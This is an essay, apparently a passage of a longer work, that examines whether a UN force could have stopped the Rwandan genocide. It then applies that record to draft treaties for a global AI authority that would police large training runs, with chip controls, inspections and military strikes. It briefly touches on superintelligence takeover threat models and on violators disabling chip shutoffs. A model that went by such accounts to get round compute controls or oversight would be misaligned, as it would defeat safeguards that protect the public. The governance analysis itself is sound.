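Dallaire said he could have prevented most of the deaths if the UN had given him enough soldiers and a stronger mandate. In January 1997 the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Georgetown University and the US Army convened a panel of senior officers from several countries to test this claim. The panel considered what a force could have done, how large it needed to be and when it had to arrive. US Army colonel Feil reported the panel's conclusions and his own research in *Preventing Genocide* (1998).

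Dallaire's plan called for five battalions, about 5,000 troops in all, with authority under Chapter VII to use deadly force against the killers. Two battalions would land at Kigali and secure the capital, while special forces silenced the radio stations that were inciting the murders. A third would drive in from Uganda and down the eastern side of the country. The last two would secure the north-west and west, then move south. Dallaire expected the RPF to stop fighting once the massacres ended.

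Some of the panel doubted that the RPF would give up a war it was winning. They also pointed out that most of the killing took place behind government lines, so a force that acted only against the genocide would seem to help the rebels. They preferred to land all 5,000 troops at once, with more helicopters, and to halt the RPF's advance as well as the massacres. Feil suggested the ready brigade of the American 101st Airborne Division as a model, and estimated that it would need 90 to 100 flights by long-range transport aircraft.

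The report concluded that such a force could have changed the outcome if it had arrived between about 7 and 21 April. The officers thought that only a massive force would have been enough after the last week of April. They knew what such operations involve, but one of them was Dallaire, whose claim they were judging. Their two-week window also depends on the assumption that the killing began in and around the capital and could have been stopped before it spread to the countryside.

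### Kuperman's arithmetic

Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist, attacked this idea by comparing how fast the killers worked with how fast aircraft could bring troops. In the scenarios he tested, according to Kuperman, in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, no force would have saved more than a quarter of the Tutsi victims. His calculation has five steps:

- **Victims.** He projected the 1991 census forward to get 650,000 Tutsi in Rwanda before the genocide. Aid organisations identified about 150,000 survivors, so about 500,000 died.
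- **Pace.** According to survivors, most of the churches, schools and stadiums where Tutsi had gathered fell to attackers before 21 April. He estimated that about 250,000 were dead by then and 350,000 by late April.
- **Knowledge.** From press, human rights and UN reports, he concluded that President Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide before about 20 April.
- **Airlift.** A force of 13,500 with 200 helicopters weighs 26,550 tons. Because Rwanda is landlocked and the region's airfields were small, he allowed 800 tons a day, which gives 33 days of flying. Preparation and unloading bring the total to about 40 days.
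- **Operations.** The first troops would secure Kigali and separate the two armies. Another 6,000 would then spread across the countryside and end the large massacres in the fourth or fifth week after the order, between 15 and 25 May.

He repeated the exercise for two smaller interventions.

| Intervention | Where it would act | Large massacres end | Tutsi saved | Share of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
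| Large: 13,500 troops | Whole country | 15–25 May | 125,000 | 25% |
| Medium: 6,000 troops, 10,000 tons | Six prefectures (provinces) in the south and west | 11 May, in that zone | 100,000 | 20% |
| Small: aircraft only | Patrols from neighbouring countries | No set date | 75,000 | 15% |

In Kuperman's estimates, the medium force saves almost as many people as the large one because it avoids the fighting between the armies and reaches threatened civilians sooner. His figure for aircraft is the least certain, because he assumed that air patrols might have prevented half of the roughly 150,000 Tutsi deaths after late April.

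The number of Tutsi in Rwanda before the genocide is also uncertain. Some accounts put it at one million, which would imply about 850,000 deaths. Kuperman rejects that figure, but if it were right and the killing followed the same course, the large force would have saved more than 210,000 people, the same percentage of the victims as in his estimate.

### When governments knew, and where the troops were

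This estimate depends mostly on the assumptions that nobody could have given the order before 20 April and that the troops had to come from the United States.

Alison Des Forges, a Human Rights Watch consultant who wrote the organization's history of the genocide, disputed the date. In *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000), she argued that by 8 April American officials knew that extremists had murdered the legitimate leaders, were claiming control of the government and had armed militias, and that soldiers were killing Tutsi both inside and outside the capital. In a study three months earlier, the CIA had predicted half a million deaths if violence resumed.

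Kuperman replied that only one of this study's three scenarios predicted killing on such a scale, and that Des Forges herself had not raised the possibility of genocide in a newspaper article of 17 April. He is probably right that few people abroad understood the nationwide plan in the first week, but governments did not need to prove genocide before acting. By 8 April they knew that soldiers had killed a prime minister and ten peacekeepers and were murdering civilians, and France had sent its evacuation force within hours of the crash.

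We can estimate the effect of both assumptions using the medium force. Kuperman gives it three weeks from the order to the end of large massacres. Flying in 10,000 tons at 800 tons a day takes up twelve and a half of those days, so a force already in Uganda with its equipment might have needed about nine. It could have saved at most 500,000 people minus those already dead when the killing stopped.

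| Date of order | Troops flown from the United States, 21 days | Troops already nearby, 9 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Ends 11 May; about 100,000 saved (Kuperman's estimate) | Ends 29 April; up to 150,000 saved |
| 8 April | Ends 29 April; up to 150,000 saved | Ends 17 April; up to 315,000 saved |

The last figure is based on the first 250,000 deaths being spread evenly over 7 to 21 April. The three new figures are upper limits, because they are calculated as if the killing had stopped everywhere on one day, and 6,000 troops could not have covered the whole country. Even at these limits, an earlier order or a shorter journey alone would have helped only modestly, though a force with both might have saved more than half the victims.

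A standing UN brigade would have shortened the journey to Rwanda only if the UN had based it in the region or moved it there beforehand. Otherwise it would have depended on American aircraft and the same small airfields. It might also have been deployed elsewhere, since the UN had about 70,000 peacekeepers in the field, many of them in Bosnia and Somalia. One participant in the officers' conference said that UN planners might not even begin contingency planning for a worsening crisis without the Security Council's approval.

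The warnings of January and February gave the UN time to move troops beforehand. Belgium asked for a stronger force and mandate in those months, but the United States and Britain blocked it. Kuperman, the chief sceptic about late intervention, thinks this reinforcement would have had a good chance of averting the genocide. Another 3,500 good troops in Kigali, with armoured vehicles and permission to seize weapons, would have brought the total to 5,000, or about sixteen for every thousand residents, a ratio at which armies have historically contained severe disorder.

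### Whether the troops could have stopped the killing

Kuperman argues that 5,000 troops arriving after the massacres began would have been too few. Once they had secured the airport and separated the armies, about 1,000 would have been left to police Kigali, roughly three for every thousand residents. In the countryside, their commander would have had to choose between concentrating them, which would have left most areas unprotected, and scattering them in groups small enough to be attacked. The United States sent more than 20,000 troops each to Haiti, Panama and the Dominican Republic, all of which had smaller populations than Rwanda.

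The officers on the 1997 panel expected shock to matter more than numbers. They thought the killers, many of them armed with machetes, would back down if a modern force seized key points across the country at once. Some evidence supports this. Feil notes that even the remaining force of about 450 peacekeepers gave significant protection to thousands of people in the capital, and that the French saved thousands in the south-west without losing a soldier. Des Forges adds that Belgian military records describe peacekeepers deterring killings when they were allowed to use their weapons. On two occasions, outraged telephone calls from foreign governments were enough to stop attacks on hundreds of Tutsi sheltering in a Kigali hotel.

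Kuperman agrees that the extremists usually avoided large massacres where foreigners were watching, but attributes this to their hope of keeping foreign armies out. Once an intervention was on its way, they would have had no reason to hold back and might have hurried to kill the remaining witnesses, as militias did ahead of the RPF's advance. This danger is serious for a force that takes weeks to arrive, but much smaller for one that can land before the organisers have time to react.

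Early action might also have kept many Rwandans from joining the killing. According to Human Rights Watch, the organisers used two weeks of international inaction to argue that the genocide could succeed, and they silenced opponents and recruited more killers. Kuperman's own account of the provinces partly supports this. Butare, which had a large Tutsi population, stayed relatively calm until the government removed its Tutsi prefect on 18 April, and large-scale killing reached Gitarama only around 21 April. But the killing had begun on 7 April in much of the country, so a force that secured only the capital would have been too late for many people.

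The boldest claim is that the original force could have stopped the genocide. Tripodi (2025), in *Rwanda 1994*, blames senior leaders who lacked the determination and competence to use the troops they had. The 1999 inquiry comes close to agreeing, finding that 2,500 troops "should have been able to stop or at least limit" such massacres. But it also found that the force was barely functioning. Most units had only one or two days' drinking water, the Bangladeshi battalion soon stopped responding to headquarters, and the Belgians were taking orders from their own evacuation troops.

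Those evacuation troops were better soldiers, but Kuperman calculates that Hutu forces in the capital outnumbered them five to one, and the RPF had threatened to attack them if they stayed. They could probably have protected more places like the abandoned school, but it is much less likely that they could have ended the killing across the country.

### Whether the Council would have sent them

The Council's debates are the strongest evidence against the idea that a ready force would have saved Rwanda. On 13 April Nigeria proposed a draft resolution to strengthen the mission. Two days later, according to the inquiry's account of the UN records, the United States said it would accept only a withdrawal, because it saw no useful role for peacekeepers in such conditions. Britain and Russia wanted a much smaller force, and the United States then said it could accept that too. Boutros-Ghali's report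 of 20 April offered reinforcement as one of three options. Britain called reinforcement unfeasible, citing Somalia, and the next day the Council voted unanimously to cut the mission.

The Council was therefore reducing a force already in Rwanda. Belgium's departure had greatly weakened it, but the United States and Britain objected to the mission's purpose and danger, and having another 5,000 soldiers on call would not have resolved those objections.

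Kaysen and Rathjens disagree. They think the Council might well have authorised a volunteer force in late April, because no government would have been risking its own soldiers. They assume American help with transport. The inquiry's findings give their view some support. UN officials repeatedly cut their proposals to what they thought governments would accept, and several African states wanted to know about costs and logistics before promising troops. With a brigade ready, the Secretary-General could have made a much stronger case for reinforcement.

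On 29 April, when the estimated death toll was about 200,000, Boutros-Ghali asked the Security Council to consider forceful action. His representative reported on 3 May that there was "no support from any delegation" for enforcement. The Council did not approve 5,500 troops until 17 May, under a plan that allowed them to use force only in self-defence. The United States, which issued PDD-25 that month, pressed for the consent of the Rwandan parties and for delaying most of the deployment. One of those parties, the government whose supporters were carrying out the genocide, held a seat on the Council.

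A shortage of troops then added to the delay. According to Scheffer, none of the nineteen governments with standby commitments agreed to contribute. The few African countries that were willing needed equipment and money. An American diplomat recalled in the Foreign Service Journal (2019) that officials from several departments discussed what colour to paint the armoured vehicles at a meeting in late May. A standing force would have removed much of this delay, but more than two-thirds of the victims were already dead by 17 May, according to Kuperman's figures.

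At the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999), Carlsson attributed the failure to a lack of both resources and commitment. The French operation was a rare case in which the Council was offered both. France formally proposed it on 20 June, and the Council approved it two days later with ten votes in favour, one more than it needed, and five abstentions. The inquiry regretted that France had not contributed its troops to the UN force, which had been looking for soldiers for over a month. But France had been close to the Hutu government, and the RPF distrusted French motives. A neutral UN brigade would have avoided that problem, but the Council would still have had to agree to send it.

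## What proposals for a global AI authority say about armed enforcement

Since 2023, researchers have drafted treaties to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and at least one draft would let states use military force against anyone who breaks the limits. In these proposals, a global AI authority is an international body that would set the limits, check that states keep to them, or both. No such body exists. Anyone designing one has to answer the questions that kept Article 43 from being carried out: who decides to use force, whose troops go, who commands them and who pays.

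### What the authority would police

The limits mainly concern training, the computation that turns a neural network into a working model. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The largest models need so many that developers run thousands of specialised chips together. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so inspectors could trace them far more easily than ideas.

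*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic. The paper defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs above 10²². It also restricts research into better training methods, because they would let a smaller run produce an equally capable model. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power together than that of sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, which would have cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

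Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, so they would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. A hidden cluster of 16,000 H100s would need less than eighteen hours at full speed, or about a day and a half at half speed.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with chips already installed might break their proposed agreement quickly and leave others little time to respond, which is one reason some authors want force available. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft agreement keeps both so that people can go on using existing AI, and therefore relies more heavily on a credible threat of force.

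The authors also think that a single failure anywhere could be fatal. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring weapons, but they believe an AI agreement could not survive the creation of one superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, argued in Time in 2023 that governments should fear war between states less than a breach of the ban.

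The draft starts from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but a reader can accept the danger the book describes without accepting this remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book makes a much fuller case for the danger than for a treaty as the best remedy or for enacting one now.

### Reporting to the Security Council

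*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft treaty, left the use of force to the Security Council. It proposed banning AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. Each state would enforce the rules at home and rehearse emergency plans, such as stopping a training run as it reached the limit. States would also investigate credible threats and report to the Council anyone they suspected of building highly dangerous AI.

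The draft treaty only commits states to negotiate in good faith about creating an international agency, which would later verify compliance. It has no clause on force, troops, command or the cost of an operation. The Security Council would presumably authorise willing states to act, as it has done since 1950, but a permanent member accused of a violation could veto the authorisation.

The November 2025 draft has largely replaced this text. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) used the 2025 draft as its model for studying how states might eventually relax such limits. The paper proposed conditions for ending an agreement but no new enforcement powers.

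### Permission for states to act themselves

The 2025 draft would create an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, that would decide by consensus, and a technical body under it. The technical body would track chips and review training runs, but it would have no troops and would depend mainly on governments for intelligence. The United States and China would also run their own checks, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned.

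Any party could accuse another, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A hidden cluster of 16,000 chips could finish its run in that time. The Executive Council could also order an inspection, with access within 24 hours, but only by consensus, so either founding member could block one on its own territory.

Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions", up to military force against AI hardware and facilities. A party may take them if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the party should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

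The acting state judges the evidence and decides whether to act. The Executive Council may recommend action, but the state does not need its approval. The state uses its own forces under its own command. The draft does not specify who pays for the operation, although members of the Executive Council would fund the coalition's regular budget. No party has to take part, but the other parties promise not to impede reasonable measures or retaliate against an action that meets the conditions.

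These powers would apply well before anyone was close to superintelligence. Under Article II, parties must assume that unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An unauthorised run about a quarter of that size could therefore expose a country to force, if force was also necessary and proportionate.

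Under the draft's safeguards, the acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seize territory or use the action to change a government. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but its decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. An action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, but the draft does not specify which body certifies this.

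The legal basis for armed enforcement is weak. Article XII of the agreement extends the UN Charter's right of self-defence to pre-emptive action, but that right covers armed attacks, and training a model is not an armed attack. States that signed the agreement have arguably consented in advance, much as African Union members accepted possible intervention when they joined. But Article XII also applies to states that never signed and so have not consented. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

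The authors concede that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated. They wrote theirs down to strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. Their precedents include the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Security Council had not expressly authorised either. The authors note that these precedents show governments can take such measures but do not prove that the measures work.

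### Chips, sanctions and mutual fear

Some proposals would rely on non-military pressure. The 2025 draft also starts with such pressure, by denying non-parties AI chips and the equipment to make them. This could slow a country that still had to buy its chips, but would do little to stop one that had already hidden enough of them.

Finke describes a stronger version from the literature, in which states hold "keys" to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Nobody would need to send troops, and the response could be almost immediate. But a government could also withhold its key in an unrelated quarrel and stop lawful work. Finke hopes states will build such a system but does not assume they will. Finke expects that without it, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

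In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that strong enforcement may be unnecessary. They reason that a race to superintelligence would risk war, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody race, and would race only if it expected its rival to. They call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

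Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1, as in their example. Suppose also that if only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

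The result depends on how much a leader values racing alone. If a leader thinks that winning is worth 12 instead of 2, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the agreement needs a penalty. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and understand the danger. Scher and colleagues want force available in case a leader wrongly believes that superintelligence would be a benefit. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how many leaders will come to share their fears, and neither has much evidence on that.

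*The Manhattan Trap* also leaves a role for force, as deterrence that no treaty clause would govern. It suggests that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough", because rivals might attack a country that was close to superintelligence.

### A force belonging to the authority

Neither draft treaty would give the authority soldiers of its own. Scher and colleagues centralise only the functions they think cannot work otherwise, and leave verification and enforcement largely to states so that the United States and China give up as little autonomy as possible. Finke's summary of the literature lists sanctions, escalation to the Security Council and shared keys as options for enforcement, but no international force.

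| Design | Who finds a violation | Who decides on force | Whose troops, command and money | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and report to the Security Council | States, and later an agency | Security Council | Not specified | Miotti, 2023 |
| States permitted to act | Any party, helped by the technical body | The acting state | Its own troops and command; cost not specified | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
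| The authority's own force | The authority | The authority | The authority's | None |
| Chip supply and sanctions only | States or inspectors | Nobody | None needed | No separate treaty; some clauses in the 2025 draft |

### What governments had endorsed by December 2026

Governments have discussed testing and oversight much more than penalties. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, President Trump brought together AI executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

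The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to common methods of evaluation, accountability under national authorities and faster warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control. The declaration contains no sanctions and no mention of force, and it leaves open whether governments need a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents. Its first list of signatories includes nine companies and nine governments, among them France, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not the United States or China. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

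In a message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then.

At the same summit, António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His successor will have to pursue it. Guterres had complained in September that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The UN's list of the framework's contents, reproduced in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), covers safety measures, testing, standards, transparency,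 independent evaluation and help for poorer countries, but not enforcement.

The United States and China, the two governments that any of the designs would most need, have promised less. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that promise.

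## What the UN record implies for arming an AI authority

States never gave the UN forces on call, and a global AI authority would have to ask the same states for troops. They might be more willing to provide them if they fear a forbidden AI project more than they feared most of the wars the UN was trying to stop.

### Who has drawn the comparison

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), by the Singapore law professor Chesterman, comes closest to applying the UN record to an AI authority. Chesterman retells the Charter's origins while reviewing a book by the historian Waqar Zaidi on attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. He notes that many early supporters of an international force had in mind their own country's forces operating under an international flag. He then traces how that idea gave way to Article 43, which states never put into practice.

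Chesterman finds the same faith in international experts behind proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. He doubts that governments want such an agency. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention one. He does not ask whether an AI authority should have troops.

In a later essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A crisis may not be enough, though. The Second World War persuaded states to accept a duty to supply troops under Article 43, but they never carried it out. A disaster caused by AI might likewise produce an ambitious treaty whose most demanding clause nobody implements.

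*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies a closer parallel, the Baruch Plan of June 1946. The United States proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear activities, with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and no veto to protect them. The Soviet Union's counter-proposal kept the veto and left punishment to each country's own laws. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

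The Military Staff Committee was struggling with Article 43 in the same months, and Gromyko spoke for the Soviet Union on both subjects. The two failures are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly warn that their own case is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed.

None of these authors compares the UN with an AI authority requirement by requirement. The comparison below and its time estimates are inferences from the UN record.

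### The five requirements

An AI authority would first need a decision to use force. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that most AI chips are in American data centres and that the United States and China dominate AI development. An authority that reported to the Security Council could therefore not use force against the two countries most likely to build dangerous AI, since both have a veto.

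A new body could adopt a different voting rule, as Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, wanted in 1946. Critics such as Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, thought this would change little, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could only threaten war, which required no vote. Enforcement is less difficult against weaker states, and the Council has authorised force against several of them. Such cases may become more common, since the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

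An AI authority would probably find troops more easily than the UN did for Rwanda. Governments withheld soldiers from wars that did not threaten them, but superintelligence might threaten everyone. *Article XII*, a version of the draft treaty clause on force from If Anyone Builds It, calls developing superintelligence anywhere on earth a threat to all parties. *The Closing Window* argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others, but concedes that they might be unwilling to commit to force.

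The task would also be narrower. Ending a civil war can take thousands of infantry for years, while disabling a known data centre might take a few aircraft one night. But few states could do this against a well-defended target. If the chips were underground or spread over many sites, the job might need soldiers on the ground and would begin to resemble the operations that governments have refused to join.

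Command would be at least as hard to share as it was in 1947, when all five permanent members insisted on national commanders for their contingents. A government planning to strike a data centre would rely on secret intelligence, which it would be very unlikely to share with a headquarters that included officers from rival states. The authority could supply evidence and a legal finding, but the attacking state would almost certainly keep command.

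Funding would be a smaller problem for a strike, because the state that carried it out would pay for it. The authority would still need regular income for its inspectors. If it charged members as the UN does for peacekeeping, the United States and China would together owe about half the budget. Both have paid the UN late, and either could weaken inspections by paying the authority late.

Deployments would be delayed in countries where parliament must vote on each one, although some of these countries, such as Germany, let the government act first in an emergency. Private companies own much of the computing power used for AI, so a company might also break the rules. If it did so in a country whose government supported the rules, that country's own police and courts could stop it. Foreign force would be necessary only if the government ran the project itself or protected the company running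 it.

### A forbidden training run

Suppose inspectors report a hidden data centre training a model above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Suppose also that the authority, like the nuclear inspectors, must take the matter to the Security Council. Earlier UN cases give a range of times for each step.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 2 days (French force for Rwanda, 1994) | Almost 4 months (Kuwait, 1990) |
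| Troops | 2 days after the vote (Libya, 2011) | Nearly 9 months after the vote (Haiti, 2023–2024) |
| Command | No delay if one state leads | About 2 weeks after the vote to settle on NATO (Libya, 2011) |
| Money | No delay if the attackers pay | Weeks or months if the General Assembly must approve a budget |
| National law | No delay if the government may act first | Weeks or months (Kenya's court case, 2024) |

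Some of these steps can overlap. On the fastest path, an attack comes about four days after the report. Nearly five and a half months passed between the invasion of Kuwait and the first coalition bombs. If a permanent member vetoes the resolution, the process stops at the first step.

The time inspectors have depends on the size of the run and the number of chips. The table gives this time for H100 chips running at half their peak speed, and the chips' cost at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each.

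| H100 chips | Price of the chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $31 million | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 16,000 | $500 million | 35 hours | 14 days | 5 months |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |

With 16,000 chips, a state could finish a training run at the limit before the Council could vote, even at its fastest. A run ten times larger would take two weeks, so the four-day path would work only if inspectors reported the run within about ten days of its start. A run a hundred times larger would take almost five months, and a response as slow as the one over Kuwait would still come too late.

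Delay would also do more harm than it did in Kuwait, where a coalition could still reverse the invasion after five months. *The Closing Window* points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all. Bombers that arrived after the training run had ended might destroy the building while a copy of the model survived elsewhere.

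The shortest runs may not be the most dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025, took about five times as much compute to train as the limit allows. If only much larger runs are dangerous, governments would have weeks or months to respond. But better training methods keep making smaller runs more capable, so this margin will probably shrink.

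In the fast case, troops on permanent call would save at most two days. Several governments already have aircraft that could carry out the attack, so a force of the authority's own would mainly help if those governments refused to use them. Detecting the problem earlier or deciding in advance would often save more time.

### How far the record carries over

Treaty membership is the strongest evidence that the UN record applies to an AI authority, because it shows that governments have been much more willing to admit foreign inspectors than to promise soldiers. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 members, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), and 193 states belong to the body that polices the chemical weapons ban. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites. Yet no state has ever signed an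 Article 43 agreement to provide forces to the Security Council.

The non-proliferation treaty places the lightest obligations on the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. A 1946 proposal for inspections that would have bound the great powers failed. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given Washington enough information about Soviet weapons without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

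A critic could answer that the great powers were unusually hostile in 1947, and they did reach agreement later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 studies, summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the non-proliferation treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China might reach a similar point over AI, although Boudreaux thinks this unlikely until they share an understanding of what stability would require.

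Governments have also withheld troops since 1947 for reasons other than Cold War rivalry. They refused to send standby troops to Rwanda in 1994, and the EU, whose members are mostly allies, has never used its battlegroups. But the wars in question posed little direct danger to the governments that refused, so these cases are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a danger they thought might kill their own citizens.

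NATO is a better guide to that situation. Its members have placed forces under allied commanders since the early 1950s because they feared the same enemy, although the treaty still lets each government decide how to respond to an attack. If governments came to see superintelligence as a common enemy, they might accept a similar arrangement. But NATO's enemy was outside the alliance, whereas an AI authority would have to police its own most powerful members.

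Fear might also lead to the wrong kind of enforcement, with states acting alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a state would have good reason to attack a rival's project before it was finished, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. That state would act quickly with its own forces and have little reason to lend them to an international body first.

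Control over chips is the clearest difference between the two cases, because the UN never had comparable power over the means of war. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an authority could revoke licences, restrict trade, or make chips switch themselves off when they exceed a limit. An automatic shutoff could stop a training run in the time the Security Council needs to call a meeting. But it would work only on chips built for the purpose, and a violator would try to disable it.

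Governments, mainly the American one, now hold this power, and their policies change. Chesterman cites the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, which covered chips and the weights of some advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on advanced chips.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a weaker arrangement, in which chips only verify that states are keeping the rules. States that caught another state cheating would retaliate by other means, and would probably stop complying themselves. This requires no troops and no central decision, but the penalty is a renewed race that endangers the states that kept the rules as well as the one that broke them.

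### What nuclear inspectors have achieved without troops

The IAEA, founded in 1957, had 178 members by 2024. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a violation to the Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself.

Iran is the longest test of this method. In 2002 an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work. The agency inspected, found that Iran had broken its obligations and reported the case to the Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and accept extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found no breach of it, and Iran began to exceed the limits as American sanctions tightened.

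The inspectors' reports gave governments that distrusted one another a common set of facts. China, Russia and the Western powers all signed the 2015 agreement, which they could hardly have done without some trusted way to check what Iran was doing. But sanctions and diplomacy took thirteen years to produce that agreement. The delay was tolerable because Iran needed years to enrich uranium, whereas governments responding to a training run might have only days or weeks.

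Inspectors have also missed secret weapons programmes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied partly on intelligence services and whistleblowers to uncover those in Iraq and Iran. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 with limited consequences. Even so, having no inspectors was worse. The treaty banning biological weapons has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union employed more than 50,000 people in a secret biological weapons programme that came to light only after a scientist defected in 1989.

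Chemical weapons inspectors have met the same obstacle as the UN. Syria joined the ban in 2013 but kept using the weapons and obstructed investigations. The other members suspended its rights in 2021, but Russia's vetoes prevented stronger action by the Security Council.

According to the review of nuclear analogies, researchers commonly doubt that an AI agency could copy the IAEA, because software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than uranium. Many of them would have inspectors monitor chips instead, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories.

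### Whether an authority is better unarmed

Even if states agreed to arm an AI authority, there would be reasons not to. An authority that could find, judge and attack any data centre in the world would hold more power than any international body has had. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled a national superintelligence project could overthrow their government. The same danger would arise if an international body controlled both soldiers and the world's most powerful computers. Scher and colleagues concede that even their proposed agreement, which gives the authority no troops, creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is riskier.

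An authority can be powerful without soldiers. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of March 1946, on which Baruch based his proposal, an international body would have owned the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants, and spread the plants across several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch added punishments, which did not help the plan succeed, though Zaidi and Dafoe think it would probably have failed without them too.

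The opposing view is that an unarmed authority leaves force to whichever states choose to use it, often late. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that countries would have strong incentives to cheat, and that an international regulator will probably need binding enforcement powers in the long run. The nuclear record partly supports this view. Governments bombed Iraq in 1998 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, years after the first discoveries, and chose the targets and timing themselves.

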